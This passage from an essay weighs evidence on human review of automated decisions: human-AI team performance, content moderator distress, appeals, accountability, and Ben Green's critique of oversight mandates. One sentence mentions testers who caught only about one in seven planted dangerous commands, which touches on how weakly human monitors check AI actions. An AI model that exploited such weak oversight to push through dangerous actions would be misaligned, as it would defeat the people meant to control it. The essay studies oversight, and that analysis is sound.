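| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
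| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people judged 14 more hotel reviews in every 100 correctly, but they would have got another four right by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

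Most of these experiments used AI that predates current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint the same researchers released in October 2026, covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results. Across 420 papers, people working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall looks larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap. It also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

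The newer studies give more support to dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with whichever of people or AI did better alone. The division may not have caused the better results, since those experiments could have differed in other ways.

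If a benefits office's program makes fewer mistakes than its staff, these averages are a reason not to have staff approve every decision. They are less informative about an official who can phone the applicant and learn something the program doesn't know. They also combine measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. The office still has to find out whether the program or the staff is better at its particular task, by testing each separately.

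Human reviewers also take time and disagree with one another, and some treat similar people differently, as Kentucky's judges did. A program can learn the same bias from reviewers' past decisions. But an auditor can test for it by running the program twice on one application, changing only the applicant's name, whereas a person might remember the first version.

### What the work does to moderators

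Content moderation can also harm the reviewers. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. It found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 28.8% had low wellbeing. The high response rate makes these results more reliable than those of an open survey, which the most distressed people may be the most eager to answer.

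Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This suggests the material contributes to the distress, although a single survey can't establish the cause. But half of the 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much more distress among 134 current and former moderators in Africa. Of these, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The rate was 78% among those who had moderated for Meta and 47% among those who had moderated for TikTok. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, and 62% of participants had left the job, so these percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. All the Meta moderators were former moderators, which may explain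 part of the gap between the companies.

Some causes of the moderators' distress lay outside the content they reviewed. In interviews, moderators said that recruiters had described the job as customer service or translation, and that expired work permits kept them from visiting their families. Employers could fix those problems without automating the work. Former moderators who had found other work were less distressed than those who hadn't, so dismissing moderators may not help the ones who can't find another job.

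RNZ (2024) reported that 144 moderators in Kenya volunteered for psychological assessment as part of a lawsuit, and that the assessor classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. People who join a lawsuit over their injuries aren't typical of moderators, so we can't use this figure to estimate how common the disorder is among them, but it does suggest that some have suffered serious harm.

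A study from TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators, is more reassuring. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators whom the company had offered resilience training. Over about a year, the group's secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, did not rise significantly. Burnout and resilience worsened slightly. But the researchers all worked for TaskUs and had no comparison group. They also had data from only 131 people at the last stage, and the most distressed may have left.

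The evidence that graphic material harms moderators is a good reason to let software handle it where the software is accurate, but it has little bearing on who should review benefit claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, criticises automated moderation but counts sparing moderators from this material as its main benefit. It adds that the people who train the models face similar material. A smaller team of reviewers could also see more of it per hour, because triage puts the most harmful posts first.

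### Where people are still needed

One argument for keeping people is that they can notice when a rule doesn't fit a case. Meta removed a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board accepted that the removal may have followed the rule against insulting someone's character, but found it disproportionate in context. A program that applied the rule perfectly would also have removed the comment, and the removal would have counted as correct in a test of the program's accuracy.

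A moderator who had to follow the same rule couldn't have saved the comment either, so this argument is a weak reason to have a person make every decision. It is a better reason to allow appeals to someone who may depart from the rule, and to have people revise the rule afterwards. On the Board's recommendation, Meta began alerting users who were about to post something that might break the rules, so that they could edit it first. In 12 weeks of 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these alerts, far more than any appeals team could have handled. A person should make the decision from the start where exceptions are common and mistakes are serious, for example when a court considers taking a child from its parents.

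Another argument is that an organisation owes people reasons and a hearing, even when its decision is right. A program can write out reasons, but a hearing is pointless unless whoever hears the case can change the result. Many users whose accounts Meta had disabled told the Oversight Board they never received an explanation. Many also thought no person had been involved even in their appeals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. This argument mostly supports having a person hear appeals. If the harm would be hard to undo, as when a family would lose its home, the hearing has to come before the decision.

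Someone must also answer for mistakes. A reviewer who approves 500 decisions a day is a poor choice, because she didn't select the software or set its threshold. The manager who did can answer for all the decisions, including those nobody reviewed. Accountability therefore requires named people who set the rules, test the system and can stop it. It justifies having a person review each case only if that person has real control over the outcome.

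Machine errors also repeat. Suppose 1,000 moderators each decide 100 posts a day, and one of them misreads an exception that applies to 1% of posts. She makes about one mistake a day. If a model with the same misunderstanding decides all 100,000 posts, it makes 1,000 mistakes a day. But people can find the fault by checking a small sample. A random sample of 300 posts would contain about three of the mistakes, and one correction to the model would stop all 1,000 daily mistakes. This supports regular audits by people who can change the system.

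Finally, models trained on past decisions need new human judgments as language changes. EFF cites research from 2025 on labelled data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which contained errors partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke these languages. The remedy is to have fluent speakers regularly label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. If people reviewed only appeals, the model would learn mostly from disputed cases, and reviewers who approved its proposals all day might label its mistakes as correct.

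### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the organisation should be using the machine at all. Ben Green (2021) thinks that rules requiring human oversight can distract from that question. His paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. In London, for instance, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

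Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. Green argues that such a promise lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame staff for its failures.

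In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, Green argues, the court should first establish that it is good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion can't substitute for that.

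Green rejects both full automation and a general ban on algorithms. He wants agencies to justify a high-stakes system in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't proceed without approval. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban however accurate they became. For the rest, he suggests these roles:

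| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm isn't trustworthy** | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

For decisions listed in the table as "mostly or only people", Green would let an algorithm contribute only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. He also warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when a trustworthy algorithm applies a simple rule.

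A weakness of this proposal is that the existing system keeps running while the new one has to be proven. Suppose a licensing office wrongly decides 6% of its 50,000 applications a year, and a program would get 4% wrong. A year spent on approval would then result in 1,000 additional mistakes. Green notes that an agency can make other reforms in the meantime. It could also run the program alongside its staff without acting on the results, which would produce the evidence he asks for.

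EFF and the Oversight Board ask for less proof in advance, and both write about platforms rather than governments. EFF would let software assist moderators by flagging and ranking posts, but not replace them. People would interpret context and decide appeals. EFF wants regular audits and opposes laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

People could decide every appeal, but it would be demanding. At five minutes each, the 165 million appeals in the European Commission's report on two years of the Digital Services Act would take 13.75 million hours. If a reviewer has 1,500 productive hours a year, that is about 4,600 people working for two years across all the platforms.

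The Oversight Board considers automation essential at this scale. It wants continual tests of how systems perform for the users most at risk, and it wants people notified whether a person or a machine made the decision. In its June 2026 recommendations on disabled accounts, it asks for human review to be prioritized "in edge cases", a narrower demand than EFF's.

The Board made this request in a case where review had failed. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew. Meta removed a post that insulted her but identified the threats only on a second review, and then permanently disabled the account. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the delay. It asked for a more detailed framework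 for reviewers to make them less likely to miss credible threats.

Green would run the test before the system launches, while the Board mostly examines what has already gone wrong. EFF relies more than either on having a person available afterwards. These safeguards could work together, since a test before launch can't cover every new kind of case and appeals don't help people who never complain.

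### Is token review worse than none?

If Green is right, a signature from someone who barely looks could do more harm than openly leaving the decision to the machine. One objection is that a glance still catches some errors. A clerk may notice that a letter refuses a pension to someone who applied for a parking permit. Even Anthropic's testers refused about one in seven of the planted dangerous commands.

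But people who intervene don't necessarily catch the worst errors. In the Zurich experiment, participants were slightly less likely to change the estimates that were furthest from the truth. A doctor who signs denials without opening the files can't catch errors that are visible only in the files.

Requiring a signature can also shift blame to the wrong person. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology's suppliers blamed the people who had used it, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. As Green argues, the officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers were responsible for putting such an unreliable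 tool into use.

A reviewer's signature may also stop people from challenging a decision. They may have fewer legal rights if a person appears to have made the decision, or they may assume that someone has already considered their case. Suppose a program makes 2,000 mistakes. Without a reviewer, the agency tells people that software decided, and appeals correct 15% of the mistakes, which leaves 1,700. A token reviewer catches 5%, or 100 mistakes. If appeals then correct only 8% of the other 1,900, about 1,750 mistakes remain, slightly more than without the reviewer. If appeals correct 12%, about 1,670 remain, slightly fewer than without the reviewer. The reviewer makes no difference to the total if appeals correct about 10.5%.

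An agency could compare automated decisions with routine human approval by randomly assigning cases to one of two procedures. In one, software would decide openly, with a notice and an easy appeal. In the other, an employee would give the usual quick approval. Independent experts would later judge a random sample from each group, including cases nobody appealed. They would need to record how serious each remaining mistake was, because catching one wrongful eviction may outweigh missing several small overpayments. In a third group, employees could spend the same number of hours reviewing a few cases properly, to test whether this is a better use of their time.

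That trial wouldn't show whether the promise of a reviewer leads agencies to buy worse systems or to test them less. Green argues that it reduces scrutiny, but his article doesn't measure the effect. Researchers could compare similar agencies before and after a law starts requiring a reviewer, looking at the error rates of the systems they adopt and how much testing they do first. Records of discipline and compensation would show who was held responsible for the mistakes. To study blame directly, researchers could describe the same harmful decision to different groups of people, mention a powerless reviewer to only some groups, and ask them all who should be held responsible.

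Until such evidence settles the question, the claim is most convincing where a reviewer's signature removes someone's right to contest the decision, because that person loses a useful safeguard and gains one that catches very little. It is weaker where people have the same rights with or without the signature and the reviewer at least sees the file. In content moderation, a token reviewer may also have to look at disturbing material while having almost no effect on what happens to it.
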